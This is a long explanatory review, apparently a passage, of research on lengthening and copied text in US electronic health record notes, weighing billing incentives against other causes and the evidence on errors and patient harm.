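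In the models, time alone accounts for less than half of the growth. An increase of 2.4% a year compounds to about 24% over nine years, while the median rose 60%. Much of the rest presumably reflects changes in the other factors, including staff turnover. In any given year, a clinician who joined OHSU in 2018 would write notes about 26% longer than those of a similar colleague who joined in 2005.

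Rule and colleagues say the cause of this pattern is unclear. They dated each note writer's arrival by when they first used OHSU's record system, so a doctor hired after twenty years elsewhere counts as a newcomer. Newcomers may have learned to write longer notes in training or at another hospital. They may also have set up their templates when the software could import more.

Residents wrote longer notes than other doctors, but this is harder to attribute to fees because their salaries don't depend on the level of the visit. The institution that employs them does still have a financial interest in the bill. Their notes were also less redundant than other doctors', so they were not simply copying the previous note. This fits Frayha's account of how trainees learn to write notes. Trainees may also write at length to show a supervisor that they missed nothing.

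A second set of models, limited to 2017 and 2018, included the source of the text. Each additional percentage point of templated text was associated with a 1.6% longer note, and each additional point of copied text with a 1.5% longer note. If doctors had typed as much as before and just added templated text, one point would have lengthened the average note by about 3.5%. Templates therefore seem to have replaced some typing as well as adding to it.

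### Every note in a health system

The Oregon study covered only office visits. Steinkamp and colleagues analyzed all 104 million notes that staff at Penn Medicine, the University of Pennsylvania's health system, wrote about adult patients from 2015 through 2020. The note writers included doctors, nurses, therapists, social workers and front-desk staff. The notes contained 33 billion words about nearly two million people, and the average patient's record was more than half as long as *Hamlet*.

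In total, 50.1% of this text duplicated something already in the same patient's record. Slightly more than half of the duplicated text came from the same author, and the rest came from other authors. The method required an exact match of ten words, so it missed paraphrases. It would also have counted two clinicians who used the same template as copying from each other.

The duplicated share rose from 33.0% of text in 2015 to 54.2% in 2020, which looks like much faster growth than in Oregon. Part of the rise is probably an artifact. The collection begins in January 2015, so a note from that spring had few earlier notes to match, while a note from late 2020 could match almost six years of them. Steinkamp and colleagues found that duplication increased with the number of notes in a record before leveling off near 60%. Penn's hospitals also changed to a different record system in 2017. The Oregon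 comparison used only the author's previous note, so it largely avoids the problem of uneven history. But notes at Penn also got longer every year, which a shortage of earlier text cannot explain.

Steinkamp and colleagues blame duplication on the way record systems organize information. Each encounter requires a new document, and each clinician writes a separate one, so clinicians must copy forward a fact that stays true for years or lose sight of it. As evidence, they cite nurses' care plans and doctors' progress notes, which have to be comprehensive and updated at least daily, and which consisted mostly of duplicated text. Telephone call notes had little duplication but averaged only 42 new words, so a reader would have to open about twelve to find 500 words of new information. They warn that a ban on copying would scatter information further.

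Two of the three authors had affiliations with record-software companies, and their proposed remedy is new software. But nurses also repeated text in their notes, which is hard to explain if billing is the main cause of repetition, because a nurse's care plan does not set the billing level of a doctor's visit.

### Copying in hospital notes

Wang, Khanna and Najafi used character-level metadata before Rule and colleagues did. According to Healthcare Innovation's *Clinicians Copy and Paste About Half of Text in EHR Progress Notes* (2017), they analyzed 23,630 progress notes that 460 clinicians wrote over eight months on the general medicine service at the University of California San Francisco Medical Center. In the average note, the clinician typed 18% of the text and copied 46%, and the other 36% came from templates.

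*How Original*, a conference abstract on the same notes, gives a slightly different split of 18%, 50% and 33%. It also reports that residents typed 11.8% of their text, hospital doctors who worked without trainees 14.1%, and medical students 16.2%. All three are below the overall 18%, which would be impossible if they were averages of the same notes, so they are probably medians. As in Oregon, the people with the least direct stake in the fee wrote the most. Students' notes were about 7,100 characters long and residents' about 6,700, compared with about 5,000 for the hospital doctors.

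The copied share was about three times the share in OHSU's office notes. Hospital patients get a new progress note every day, and yesterday's note is usually close to correct, so copying it saves more work than copying a note from six months ago.

However, estimates for hospitals vary widely. *Removing Temporal Note Redundancy Improves Multimodal Reinforcement Learning for Medicine* (Weng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Vawdrey and colleagues of about 2.3 million inpatient notes, in which 42% of notes used copy and paste and only 19% of the content was copied. Wang's team's figure may be so much higher because they looked only at daily progress notes on one medical service at a teaching hospital.

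The newest comparable measurement comes from *Clinical Note Bloat Reduction for Efficient LLM Use*, by Cahoon, Stanwyck and colleagues at Stanford (2026), who wanted to shorten patient records before giving them to AI models. Their database listed the templates and earlier notes used in each note, but not which text came from which source, so they wrote software that compares each note with its listed sources and flags matching passages of at least 50 characters. To catch text from unlisted sources, it also flags long passages that recur within one patient's record or appear in the records of more than five patients. It then deletes the templated passages and keeps only the first instance of each copied one.

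The software removed 47.3% of all characters from 435,797 notes on 1,000 randomly chosen patients. Two physicians reviewed samples of the flagged template text without knowing how the software had chosen them, and judged at most 6.6% of the characters to be the author's own writing. The researchers had no reliable way to check the copied text.

Of the flagged characters, 77% were copied, 20% templated and 3% both, nearly the reverse of the proportions in the Oregon study. But the two studies measured different things. The Stanford software does not flag most inserted laboratory results and vital signs, while the Oregon researchers had to assign every character to one of three sources. The Stanford sample also included hospital notes and spanned each patient's whole history, which gave copied text many more chances to recur.

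Cahoon and colleagues also tested whether the deleted text mattered. They used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to find facts such as a patient's other illnesses in the records of 276 liver transplant patients and 100 deliveries, and compared its answers with those of clinicians who had read the charts. Removing 24% of the text from the transplant notes and 31% from the obstetric notes barely changed accuracy. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average score rose by 0.004 for the transplant patients and fell by 0.009 for the deliveries.

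This is good evidence that much repeated text adds nothing for someone who reads the whole record, since the first copy of each passage was still there. But doctors seldom read the whole record, and for a doctor who opens only the latest note before seeing a patient, a copied summary of past operations may be the most useful paragraph in it.

### What a template is for

Metadata can show that a sentence came from a template, but not why someone put it there. One surgeon interviewed for *Electronic Health Record Workflows in Acute Care Surgery*, an ethnographic study published in 2026, had built a department's standard templates for progress notes. The surgeon had gone through the financial and legal requirements and tried to "hit them all", including the number of body systems in the examination. The skin needed its own entry because it would not count otherwise. Colleagues who used those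 templates would have inserted text written for billing without thinking about billing, and metadata would group that text with other templated text.

Doctors also use templates for text that contains no counted elements. *Patient Digital Engagement With After Visit Summary in Ambulatory Care*, another study from 2026, examined the written instructions that patients receive after a visit, which are not part of the history or the examination. Templates supplied 55.1% of that text in primary care and 63.6% in surgical specialties, about the same share as they supplied in OHSU's office notes in 2018.

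## Evidence before 2021 on whether billing caused the growth

The doctors measured in Oregon and Pennsylvania worked under the billing rules and used the software throughout. Doctors at foreign hospitals that bought American record systems use similar software but have less financial reason to write long notes.

### The same software in other countries

*Physician Burnout in the Electronic Health Record Era* (Downing, Bates and Longhurst, 2018) contains the best-known comparison of US notes with those in other countries. The three physicians, who sometimes help hospitals launch record systems, had noticed that doctors in Australia and Singapore were excited about software that made American doctors roll their eyes. Using data from Epic, they found that US notes were on average about four times as long as notes elsewhere. They attributed the difference to text that American doctors write for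 compliance and reimbursement.

Their article is a short opinion piece. *U.S. doctors saddled with four times the amount of note taking* (White, 2018), a summary from Stanford, gives the ratio without the number of hospitals, countries or notes it is based on. KHN and Fortune report a similar figure from an analysis by Epic's staff, which put American notes at three to four times the length of those elsewhere. Both figures rest on Epic's data, so the second does little to confirm the first.

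The ratio also describes a gap at one moment rather than growth. If American notes doubled in length between 2009 and 2018, as Epic estimates, while foreign notes stayed the same length, then American notes were already about twice as long as foreign ones in 2009.

Holmgren and colleagues made a more detailed comparison in *Assessment of Electronic Health Record Use*, using Epic's logs from January to August 2019 for outpatient clinicians in 348 US health systems and 23 in Canada, Europe, the Middle East and Oceania.

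| Daily average per clinician | US | Other countries |
|---|---|---|
| Active time in the record | 90.2 minutes | 59.1 minutes |
| Writing notes | 40.7 minutes | 30.7 minutes |
| Entering orders | 19.5 minutes | 8.75 minutes |
| Handling messages | 12.5 minutes | 4.8 minutes |
| Reviewing patients' records | 17.6 minutes | 14.8 minutes |
| Share of note text from automated sources | 77.5% | 60.8% |

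American clinicians spent only a third more time on notes that may have been four times as long, probably because much of the text was automated. If the fourfold ratio applies to these clinicians, an American note has 400 characters for every 100 in a foreign note. About 310 of the 400 would be automated, compared with 61 of the 100, so automation would supply roughly five sixths of the extra text.

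The foreign clinicians had the same vendor's tools but used them less, which is evidence against the idea that convenient tools are enough to produce long notes. But notes account for only about 10 of the 31 extra minutes that American clinicians spent in the record each day compared with the foreign clinicians. The gap was proportionally much larger for orders and messages, which never added a counted element to the history or examination, so something besides visit levels must make American clinicians spend more time in the record.

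Several factors could explain the difference. American doctors have more reason to worry about malpractice suits than doctors in many of these countries. They also report more quality data. *Unintended Consequences of Nationwide Electronic Health Record Adoption* links the burden on US doctors to pay-for-performance programs, which increased the demand for structured data. Clinics also differ in whether doctors or other staff enter orders. And each organization sets up its own templates, so the same software can look quite different in Oregon and in Denmark.

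The differences persisted after Holmgren and colleagues adjusted for each organization's type, structure, size and daily number of patients. Such adjustments cannot separate the effects of billing rules from those of malpractice law, because both vary mainly between countries, which makes the effective sample closer to a handful of countries than to 371 health systems.

A comparison inside the United States would avoid some of this. The Veterans Health Administration is an obvious candidate because it pays its doctors salaries and gets most of its money from a federal budget. The early study found copied text in 9% of its progress notes, so doctors copy even where their pay doesn't depend on the level of the visit. We can't tell from this whether VHA doctors copy less than other American doctors, because the high figures from other hospitals come from much looser tests for copying.

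### Did electronic records raise the levels billed?

Billing records offer another test. If software made it easy to document more elements, coding intensity (the average level or complexity of the codes billed for a given set of patients) should have risen as doctors adopted the software.

According to HHS OIG's *Coding Trends of Medicare Evaluation and Management Services* (2012), doctors billed the higher levels of every type of E/M visit more often between 2001 and 2010. Medicare's payments for these visits grew by 48%, to $33.5 billion. The number of visits grew by only 13%, while the average payment rose 31%, from about $65 to $85, partly because the fees themselves increased. HHS OIG also identified about 1,700 doctors who billed one of the top two levels at least 95% of the time. Their patients were similar to other doctors' patients in age and diagnosis, so sicker patients are a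 less convincing explanation for this group's billing. But the investigators did not read the notes, so they could not say whether the bills were wrong.

Software can't account for all of the increase, because many doctors still used paper records. Even in 2011, only 57% of Medicare physicians used an electronic record at their main practice, according to HHS OIG's *CMS and Its Contractors Have Adopted Few Program Integrity Practices* (2014).

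Journalists nevertheless suspected the software. After a 21-month investigation, the Center for Public Integrity's *Cracking the Codes* (2013) alleged that some medical professionals had billed at much higher rates than their peers and collected billions of dollars in questionable fees. Reporters also compared hospitals, and *The Effect of Adoption of an Electronic Health Record on Duplicate Testing* cites figures showing that Medicare payments rose 47% at hospitals that received the federal incentive for electronic records and 32% at hospitals that had not adopted them. That comparison is weak because hospitals chose when to adopt, and early adopters may have been growing faster anyway.

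Adler-Milstein and Jha (2014) tried to make a fairer comparison. They expected different results. KFF Health News' *Study* reports that Jha was not surprised by the journalists' findings, while Adler-Milstein thought hospitals were already getting as much as they could from billing. MDedge's *EHR use hasn't sent Medicare payments soaring* (2014) reports that they compared 393 hospitals that adopted a basic electronic record between 2008 and 2010 with 782 similar hospitals that did not. Payment per hospital stay rose by $849 among the adopters and by $945 among the others. Adopters also did not start recording their patients as sicker, and both results seemed to support Adler-Milstein's expectation.

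Ganju, Atasoy and Pavlou (2022), in *Do Electronic Health Record Systems Increase Medicare Reimbursements*, reached the opposite conclusion. They studied computerized order entry, a component that they say fills charts with default templates and lets physicians copy from earlier charts. Hospitals reported more complex patients after adopting it, which the researchers estimated cost Medicare $1 billion a year. They also used the timing of Medicare's Recovery Audit Program, which began in six states in 2005 and went nationwide in 2010, to test the effect of audits. The increase was smaller where hospitals faced audits, and smallest where the auditors had learned to recognize templates and copied text.

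The two results conflict less than they seem to. A billion dollars a year is about $100 for each of Medicare's roughly ten million hospital stays. The $96 difference that Adler-Milstein and Jha found had a p-value of 0.673, which implies a margin of error of around $450. Their study could rule out a very large effect of the kind newspapers suggested, but not one of $100. They also studied a different kind of adoption over a shorter period, part of which fell after the audits had spread nationwide.

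### Upcoding or complete coding?

Even if software raises the bill, the extra charges may be legitimate. In *How do Hospitals Respond to Payment Incentives*, Gowrisankaran, Joiner and Lin (2016) used a change in Medicare's hospital rules to test whether they are. Medicare pays for a hospital stay mainly by diagnosis, and it pays more if the record shows a serious secondary condition. Until late 2007, a chronic disease was often enough to qualify. After that, the hospital generally had to document an acute illness or a flare-up of the chronic one. Of the patients admitted in 2006, 77.7% met the old standard, but only 40.3% would have met the new one.

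Before the change, hospitals reported more of the top-paying codes when the extra payment for them grew, a pattern consistent with upcoding. Afterwards this response disappeared, and whether a hospital had electronic records mattered more. Hospitals that already had them increased their share of top codes by 2.0 percentage points relative to other hospitals. The increase came from medical patients (2.67 points), while the share fell among surgical patients (by 1.87 points). The researchers note that surgeons use the software less.

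The researchers also looked at a case where complete documentation cost the hospital money. In late 2008 Medicare began to penalize preventable complications that arose in the hospital, such as certain catheter infections. Hospitals with electronic records reported more of them. A hospital that used its software only to inflate bills would have had no reason to report them, although the researchers point out that hiding complications was also risky because an auditor might find out.

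Gowrisankaran and colleagues conclude that the cost of documentation explains hospitals' coding after 2007 better than upcoding does. They estimate that Medicare's claims costs would rise by $1.03 billion a year if every hospital behaved like the early adopters. Ganju and colleagues report almost the same sum but treat the increase as overstatement.

Audits may help decide between these readings. Lin and Joiner examined 3.5 million audits of hospital claims from 2009 to 2015. UMass Amherst's *Study of Medicare Claims Finds Electronic Medical Records Boost Hospital Bottom Lines* reports that underpayments were 11.7% lower at hospitals with advanced electronic records, and overpayments were no higher. Lin concludes that the technology helps hospitals collect what they are owed.

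The result on underpayments is good evidence that some of the extra documentation corrected real omissions. The result on overpayments is harder to interpret, because an auditor who works from the record finds an overpayment when the record fails to support the code. Overpayments would stay unchanged whether the extra documentation was honest or was padding that supported the code, unless the auditors could detect the padding.

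For its 2014 report, HHS OIG sent a questionnaire to 18 Medicare contractors, all of which answered. Only half said they could identify copied language in electronic records. Fifteen said they could identify "overdocumentation", the practice of inserting false or irrelevant text so that a higher billing level appears justified. Only three used audit logs, which show who entered what and when. Of the four recovery auditors, whose program supplied Lin and Joiner's data, two said they could identify copied text. HHS OIG did not check any of these answers. It explained that copying is easy to miss because a reviewer usually sees one claim at a time, and copied text shows up only when someone compares several notes.

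This adds some weight to the finding that auditors who could spot templates and copied text reduced payments most. If all the added complexity had been real, their skill should have made less difference. But a hospital that expects a suspicious auditor may also give up on claims it could have defended, so we can't tell from this finding how much of the complexity was padding.

The hospital studies have a more basic limit because they concern a different payment rule from the one that supposedly lengthened office notes. The hospital rule pays by diagnosis, so a doctor gains nothing by listing fourteen body systems. The studies do show how organizations use software to satisfy a payment rule.

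### Levels and errors in doctors' own bills

*Electronic Health Record Implementation Is Associated With a Negligible Change* (2017) addresses the question more directly. It followed office visits in two departments of one academic medical center before and after each switched to Epic.

| Share of visits | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Internal medicine, level 4 | 58.3% | 59.5% |
| Internal medicine, level 5 | 6.0% | 6.2% |
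| Orthopedics, level 4 | 37.1% | 40.2% |
| Orthopedics, level 5 | 3.8% | 5.5% |

"Negligible" fits internal medicine, where nearly two thirds of visits were already at level 4 or 5, but it seems to understate the change in orthopedics, where the share of visits at those levels rose from 40.9% to 45.7% within months. The authors think better documentation of the same care is the likeliest reason, but they had only billing codes, which can't distinguish that from padding. They also had no comparison department that kept using its old records. Since levels were rising nationally, some of the change might have happened anyway.

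HHS OIG reviewed medical records for a sample of E/M claims from 2010. Clark (2014) reports that 26% of the claims were coded at too high a level and 14.5% at too low a level. HHS OIG also found that doctors who consistently billed high levels were more likely than others to have errors or missing documentation. The overbilling is what one would expect if payment influenced coding. But more than a third of the miscoded claims were coded too low and cost the doctor money, which does not suggest that doctors worked out the most profitable level at each visit.

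### What clinicians say

Clinicians have few doubts that billing caused the growth. In a 2018 national poll cited by *Comparing International Experiences With Electronic Health Records Among Emergency Medicine Physicians*, only 8% of US physicians believed that documentation was primarily for clinical purposes. The article also reports interviews with emergency physicians in the United States and Norway. Many of the Americans named electronic records as a significant cause of burnout, though one blamed "the need of documenting in excess" rather than the electronic format. The Norwegians never named their records as a cause, and the interviewer had to bring up burnout with them.

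The contrast fits the international figures on note length. It also has the same weakness, because a doctor who resents excessive documentation may blame lawyers or quality reports as much as visit levels. Survey questions can make the cause even less clear. The survey behind *Association of Electronic Health Record Design and Use Factors With Clinician Stress* (2019) sensibly treats "note bloat" and notes "focused on billing, not patient care" as separate problems, so a clinician could complain of both without believing that one caused the other.

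Doctors' answers about their own decisions deserve more trust than opinions about why American notes are long. The surgeon who built a department's templates knew why they had a separate entry for the skin. But even that surgeon could not say how long the notes would have been under another payment rule.

### Why do trainees write so much?

Rule and colleagues found that trainees write longer notes than other doctors despite earning a fixed salary, which billing alone does not easily explain.

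The usual reply is that trainees learn to write notes that support a supervisor's bill. Medicare does let a supervising doctor rely partly on a resident's note, and there is some indirect evidence that residents write with billing in mind. The emergency residents whom Berdahl and colleagues followed typically claimed to have reviewed all fourteen body systems in the billing guidelines, far more than the recordings supported. That number probably came from the guidelines, either through a teacher or through a template.

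Doctors could also pick up the habit from a shared template. *Writing Practices Associated With Electronic Progress Notes* describes two University of Washington hospitals where residents and senior hospital doctors wrote most of the daily notes. The general medicine services shared one template that imported medication lists, vital signs and laboratory results. However, a shared template cannot by itself explain why residents write more than their seniors.

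Trainees don't seem to aim at the billing thresholds very well. *Impact of Coding Curriculum on Dermatology Resident Billing* describes a program in which residents chose the billing codes. Before a course on coding, they picked too low a level in 35.2% of visits and too high a level in 8%. After the course, the figures were 35.7% and 8.9%. This was one program with 532 visits, and a resident can follow a habit without understanding its purpose. But if supervisors were training residents to maximize the bill, residents would probably pick too low a level less often.

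The length of medical students' notes is even harder to attribute to billing. Students wrote the longest notes in the San Francisco hospital study, but under Medicare's rules at the time, a supervisor could use only the review of systems and the past, family and social history from a student's note to support a bill. Their notes were therefore the least useful for billing, which suggests that much of the extra length came from inexperience or from wanting to look thorough.

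## Effects on readers, errors and patient care

As Rule and colleagues point out, a note should be judged by whether it helps or hinders the people who use it, not by its length alone. Complaints about note bloat usually combine three claims: that long notes are harder to use, that copied text carries errors, and that patients suffer as a result. Each claim needs its own evidence, because a note can be tedious but accurate, and errors that nobody reads may not harm patients.

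### What doctors read in a note

Frayha cites an estimate that a doctor who sees ten patients a day might have to review at least 85 pages of single-spaced text across nearly 700 notes. Few doctors can have time for that, so most must choose what to read.

In *What Do Physicians Read (and Ignore) in Electronic Progress Notes?*, Brown, Marquard and colleagues (2014) used an eye tracker to study which parts of a note doctors read. Ten hospitalists (doctors who specialize in hospital patients) each read three notes and then gave a mock handoff, a spoken summary for the doctor taking over. They spent the most time on the "impression and plan", where the note's author gives a diagnosis and next steps, and read it slowly. They skimmed the medication lists, vital signs and laboratory results, even when those sections were longer. Only 9% of their handoff content came from outside the impression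 and plan.

Office doctors read much the same way. Koopman, Steege and colleagues (2015), in *Physician Information Needs and Electronic Health Records (EHRs)*, asked 16 primary care physicians to prepare for return visits using two simulated notes, one about a cough and one about diabetes and other chronic conditions. The physicians usually started with the assessment and plan, then turned to the history of present illness if something didn't fit. They almost completely ignored the review of systems, which one called "a way of getting paid". Another said billing staff wanted symptoms marked there even when the doctor had already described them in the history.

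Both samples are small, but they suggest that experienced readers skip much of the text that the billing rules encouraged. If so, padding takes up less of their time than its word count implies. But a doctor who always skips the review of systems will miss any abnormal answer in it.

In *Dynamic Electronic Health Record Note Prototype*, Belden, Koopman and colleagues (2017) measured how long it takes to find such an answer. Sixteen physicians searched four simulated notes, each with a different layout, with 15 to 30 seconds allowed per task. The traditional layout put the assessment and plan last, and the three new ones put it first. Two of the new layouts also collapsed sections such as the review of systems under a header that listed any abnormal findings, and the reader could click to see the rest.

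| Layout | Median time to find abnormal symptoms | Median time to find abnormal examination findings | Odds of a correct answer, compared with the traditional layout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional | 20.0 seconds | 23.0 seconds | – |
| Plan first, two columns | 18.7 seconds | 22.0 seconds | 1.66 |
| Plan first, collapsible | 13.4 seconds | 12.2 seconds | 1.73 |
| Plan first, two columns, collapsible | 12.9 seconds | 12.6 seconds | 1.37 (not significant) |

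Collapsing the sections cut search time by about a third for symptoms and by almost half for examination findings. Moving the plan to the top did not significantly change how quickly physicians found information in it. The odds in the table leave out the examination because the last layout contained a mistake there. A physician who noticed that the header and the hidden text disagreed stopped trusting the display.

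This is fair evidence that routine normal findings make notes harder to read. But the four notes contained equal amounts of information, so the experiment tested the effect of hiding normal findings and highlighting abnormal ones, not of leaving normal findings out.

*Data-to-text summarisation of patient records* (Scott, Hallett and Fettiplace, 2013) varied the amount of text clinicians received. It tested 21 clinicians, nine of them final-year medical students, using the records of two cancer patients, which contained 43 and 11 hospital documents. Each clinician received the original documents for one patient and three computer-generated summaries for the other. With the summaries, clinicians answered ten questions about the patient's history in slightly less than half the time. They answered 80% correctly with the summaries and 75% with the full records, a difference that was not statistically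 significant.

However, the summaries also put events in order and linked treatments to the reasons for them, so brevity may not fully explain the result. The originals were collections of letters, reports and test results rather than padded notes. The student trial that Frayha cites has a similar problem. Its shorter notes also scored higher for accuracy, organization and clarity, but the students' class on note writing may explain those scores.

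In focus groups for *Writing Practices Associated With Electronic Progress Notes*, nurses and therapists said they preferred detailed notes, which helped them follow the doctors' plan and talk with families, but even they wanted to drop the laboratory and radiology sections. A doctor in Australia made a similar complaint about clutter in *Medical and nursing clinician perspectives*, a study of hospital staff, writing that it was "hard to find relevant clinical notes among the many".

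### Errors in copied text

A sentence copied from an earlier note may no longer be true. Grattan and colleagues looked for such errors in a medical intensive care unit in Oregon, where a patient's condition and treatment can change within hours.

They first measured 60,127 daily progress notes from 2017 to 2022. The median note by a resident had 10,690 characters, about three and a half single-spaced pages per patient per day. The median for attending physicians, the senior doctors who supervise residents, was 1,922. Residents' notes grew by 21% over the period, from 9,196 to 11,092 characters, while attendings' notes grew by 2%.

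Copied text rose from 42% of residents' notes in 2017 to 56% in 2022, and the share that residents typed or dictated fell from 18% to 9%. Multiplying these shares by the median note lengths gives a rough estimate that copied text grew by about 2,350 characters, which is more than the whole increase in note length, and typed or dictated text shrank by about 650.

One reviewer then took a random sample of 180 notes written by residents in 2022 and checked the copied text against orders, medication records, radiology reports and similar sources. The researchers excluded seven notes on patients who had left the unit that day. In the remaining 173, the reviewer found 521 errors, about three per note, and 86% of the notes had at least one.

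| Type of error | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | 320 | The plan does not mention an antibiotic that the patient has on order |
| Commission | 143 | "No new imaging", copied from a note two days earlier, although the patient has had two scans or X-rays in the past day |
| Outdated statement | 58 | The note says that doctors are stopping a heart drug, which they have since restarted |

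These figures are alarming, but the reviewer examined only copied text. Without an error rate for typed text, we can't tell whether copying caused the errors. A tired resident typing the plan from scratch could also forget the antibiotic.

The total number of errors in a note did not correlate with its length. Omissions and errors of commission did not rise with the share of copied text either. Only outdated statements did, and that correlation was weak (0.22, where 1 would be a perfect correlation). Copying should produce this kind of error, which makes the result more believable, but it was also the least common kind. The study could easily have missed other weak relationships, because every note in the sample contained copied text and the copied share was between 42% and 67% in the middle half of the notes.

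The count also depends on one reviewer's judgment, and no second reviewer measured how often two readers would agree. Grattan and colleagues think the count is probably too low, since the reviewer could not check some statements, such as what the patient had complained of that day. They acknowledge it could also include false alarms where a doctor placed an order shortly after signing the note.

Of the 521 errors, 450 were in the assessment and plan and the rest were in the review of imaging. The reviewer recorded none in the physical examination, although 76% of the notes had copied text there and in 10% the whole examination came from another author. This is probably because a chart contains no independent record of what an examination would have found. A chart review therefore provides little evidence about errors in the examination, which matters for the billing explanation because the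 billing rules counted so many elements there. Berdahl and colleagues had to put observers in the room with the emergency residents to find those errors.

An error in a note may also be too trivial to mislead anyone. In *Writing Practices Associated With Electronic Progress Notes*, a physician rated the copied text in 88 pairs of consecutive hospital notes for risk. The copied text carried minimal or some risk in 23 pairs (26%) and major risk in none. A second physician found minimal or some risk in 5 of 29 pairs. One example of minimal risk was a statement that surgeons would operate "today", when they had done so the day before. The 26% is lower than Grattan's 86% partly because Grattan's reviewer counted any discrepancy with the record, while these physicians asked whether the text could mislead. Grattan's patients were also in intensive care, where patients change faster than on a general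 ward.

How carefully doctors copy seems to vary a lot. *Safe Practices for Copy and Paste in the EHR* (Tsou, Lehmann and colleagues, 2017) is a systematic review for a group of clinicians, software vendors and safety experts. It cites a survey of 143 dermatology residents, 83% of whom said they had copied an earlier author's account of a patient's past, family or social history without confirming it. But it also cites a study at a veterans' hospital in which nearly 90% of copied notes had substantial edits and only 6 of 372 were unchanged.

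### Evidence of harm to patients

Tsou and colleagues included 51 publications, most of them from 2010 to early 2015, and found only two studies that related copying to clinical outcomes.

Singh and colleagues searched the records of 212,165 visits at two large veterans' medical centers over one year for primary care visits followed by unplanned care within 14 days. Physicians then judged whether the first doctor had missed a diagnosis that the available information supported, and they found 190 such errors. The doctor had copied earlier notes in 7.4% of these cases, and copying mistakes contributed to the error in 2.6%, or about five patients. The study does not describe the mistakes or what happened to the patients. Five is probably an undercount, because this method misses anyone whose condition took longer than two weeks to worsen.

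The second study, by Turchin and colleagues, followed patients with diabetes whose doctors recorded advice about diet, exercise or weight. When doctors wrote the advice in fresh words, one more counseling session a month was associated with a fourfold higher rate of patients reaching their blood sugar target. When doctors copied the wording from the previous visit, more counseling was not associated with any improvement. This is probably because some of the copied notes recorded sessions that were perfunctory or never took place, rather than because the copying itself affected patients' blood sugar.

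*Copy and Paste* (Hersh, 2007) presents a case that shows how copying can hide a mistake. A 77-year-old woman entered a teaching hospital with diarrhea and dehydration after chemotherapy for ovarian cancer. Years earlier, she had had a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung, after a hip operation. According to Tsou and colleagues, the admission note said that she should receive heparin to help prevent clots, but nobody ordered it. After she moved to another service, doctors copied the statement for five days, presumably assuming that she was getting the drug. Shortly after she went home, she developed another pulmonary embolism and had to return to the hospital.

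Copying did not cause the original mistake, which was the missing heparin order. But each new note seemed to confirm that she was receiving heparin, so her doctors had less reason to check. Heparin might not have prevented the clot, because some patients develop one despite taking it.

Malpractice cases provide more examples but don't show how often such errors occur. In a case described by Tsou and colleagues, an emergency department sent a man home with a newly diagnosed irregular heartbeat and told him to see his doctor for a stress test. His doctor failed to diagnose heart disease and copied the same assessment and plan through 12 visits over two years. The man died of a heart attack, and the doctor was liable for his death. Grattan and colleagues cite an analysis of legal claims that implicated documentation errors in settled cases. But lawsuits mostly follow bad outcomes, and copied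 text helps a plaintiff's lawyer make a doctor look careless, whether or not it affected the treatment.

Tsou's group also examined 12 reports of copying problems that health care organizations had submitted to a patient safety organization between 2013 and 2015. The problems included X-ray results in the wrong patient's chart and two pathology specimens with the same label. None of the reports described serious harm, though Tsou and colleagues note that clinicians had only recently begun to recognize and report such problems.

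### Readmissions and bans on copying

Grattan and colleagues write that studies have linked heavy duplication of text to readmissions and hospital-acquired infections, and that banning copy and paste reduces readmissions. The research behind these claims is weaker than Grattan and colleagues suggest.

The main source on the effect of a ban is *Restricted use of copy and paste in electronic health records* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2022). The researchers used inpatient records from 2016 to 2018 to study whether restricting doctors' use of copy and paste improved care, including readmissions within 14 days. In the paper's full title, they claim only that the restriction "potentially improves healthcare quality". Because they worked with past records from a single hospital in Taiwan, they could not easily separate the effect of the restriction from that of other changes there. A hospital that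 limits copying may well be tightening other practices at the same time. Comparing it with similar hospitals that had not restricted copying would have helped.

The study of hospital-acquired conditions that Grattan and colleagues cite used notes only from patients who already had such a condition, so it cannot show whether copying makes one more likely.

Differences in how sick patients are could also explain any link between duplicated text and bad outcomes. Sicker patients stay longer, so their doctors write more notes and have more earlier text to copy. They also have more time to catch an infection and are more likely to return to the hospital after discharge. Grattan's data fit part of this pattern, since outdated statements became slightly more common the longer a patient had been in the hospital. A convincing study would have to compare equally sick patients or randomly assign some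 wards to work without copying.

### The case for copying

In a survey that Tsou and colleagues cite, 82% of physicians said that copying and pasting text should continue, and nearly 80% agreed that it had improved the documentation of a patient's whole hospital stay. A quarter thought it made mistakes in patient care more likely. Patient Safety Solutions' *The Copy and Paste ETTO* (2017) reports that only 3% of the physicians in this survey said they had made an error because copied text had confused them. That figure is probably too low, because a doctor misled by old text may never find out.

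A running account of a hospital stay helps continuity of care, because a patient may meet several teams in a week and each new team can read what the others did. At one hospital, residents kept extra test results in the daily note so they could later turn it into a discharge summary. Those results clutter the note for a colleague reading it on the fourth day, but they save work at discharge. Copying can also prevent errors, because a doctor who has to retype a long medication list may get a dose wrong. Even PSNet's *Sloppy and Paste*, which describes how a false history of pulmonary embolism entered a patient's record, accepts that copying can be a legitimate way to save time.

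Copying text may not save doctors time. Grattan and colleagues cite studies of outpatient clinics in which doctors who copied did not finish their charts sooner, and some finished later or did more of the work after hours. This doesn't prove that copying wastes time, since doctors who are already behind may copy more. In the Oregon intensive care unit, residents typed a smaller share of the text on days when they had more notes to write, though they made up the difference mostly with templates.

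### How much harm is established

Copied text has contributed to serious harm in individual cases, and one study found that it contributed to about five diagnostic errors in a year. Tsou and colleagues call the evidence of direct risk to patients "sparse", and the later work on readmissions does little to change that. The rest of the case for harm is an inference that, because outdated statements are common and doctors rely on notes, some of those statements must mislead someone. This is reasonable, especially in intensive care. But Grattan and colleagues did not study whether any of the 521 errors affected treatment, and doctors on the unit could also check the orders and monitors or ask the nurse at the bedside.

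The inference is even weaker for text that doctors added to reach a billing level. In the heparin and heart-attack cases, the copied text that mattered was in the plan, which did not contain counted elements. The review of systems did contain them, but most of the physicians Koopman and colleagues studied skipped it. The best-measured effect of padding on readers is therefore lost time, about seven to ten seconds per search if Belden and colleagues' simulated notes are a guide.

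Routine lines in the history can also be dangerous. Tsou and colleagues describe an infant with a fever and a rash who had recently traveled to a country where tuberculosis is common. The first note recorded no exposure to the disease, and later notes repeated that line for two weeks. The child turned out to have tuberculous meningitis and was left with lasting disabilities.

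## The 2021 billing reform and local redesigns of the note

Berdahl and colleagues quote a 2017 statement in which CMS called Medicare's documentation guidelines "potentially outdated", especially the requirements for history and examination. CMS and the AMA removed those requirements from office billing on January 1, 2021. This gave researchers something close to a test of the billing explanation, because if doctors had been padding office notes to reach a higher billing level, most of their reason to do so was now gone.

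### One fee or several?

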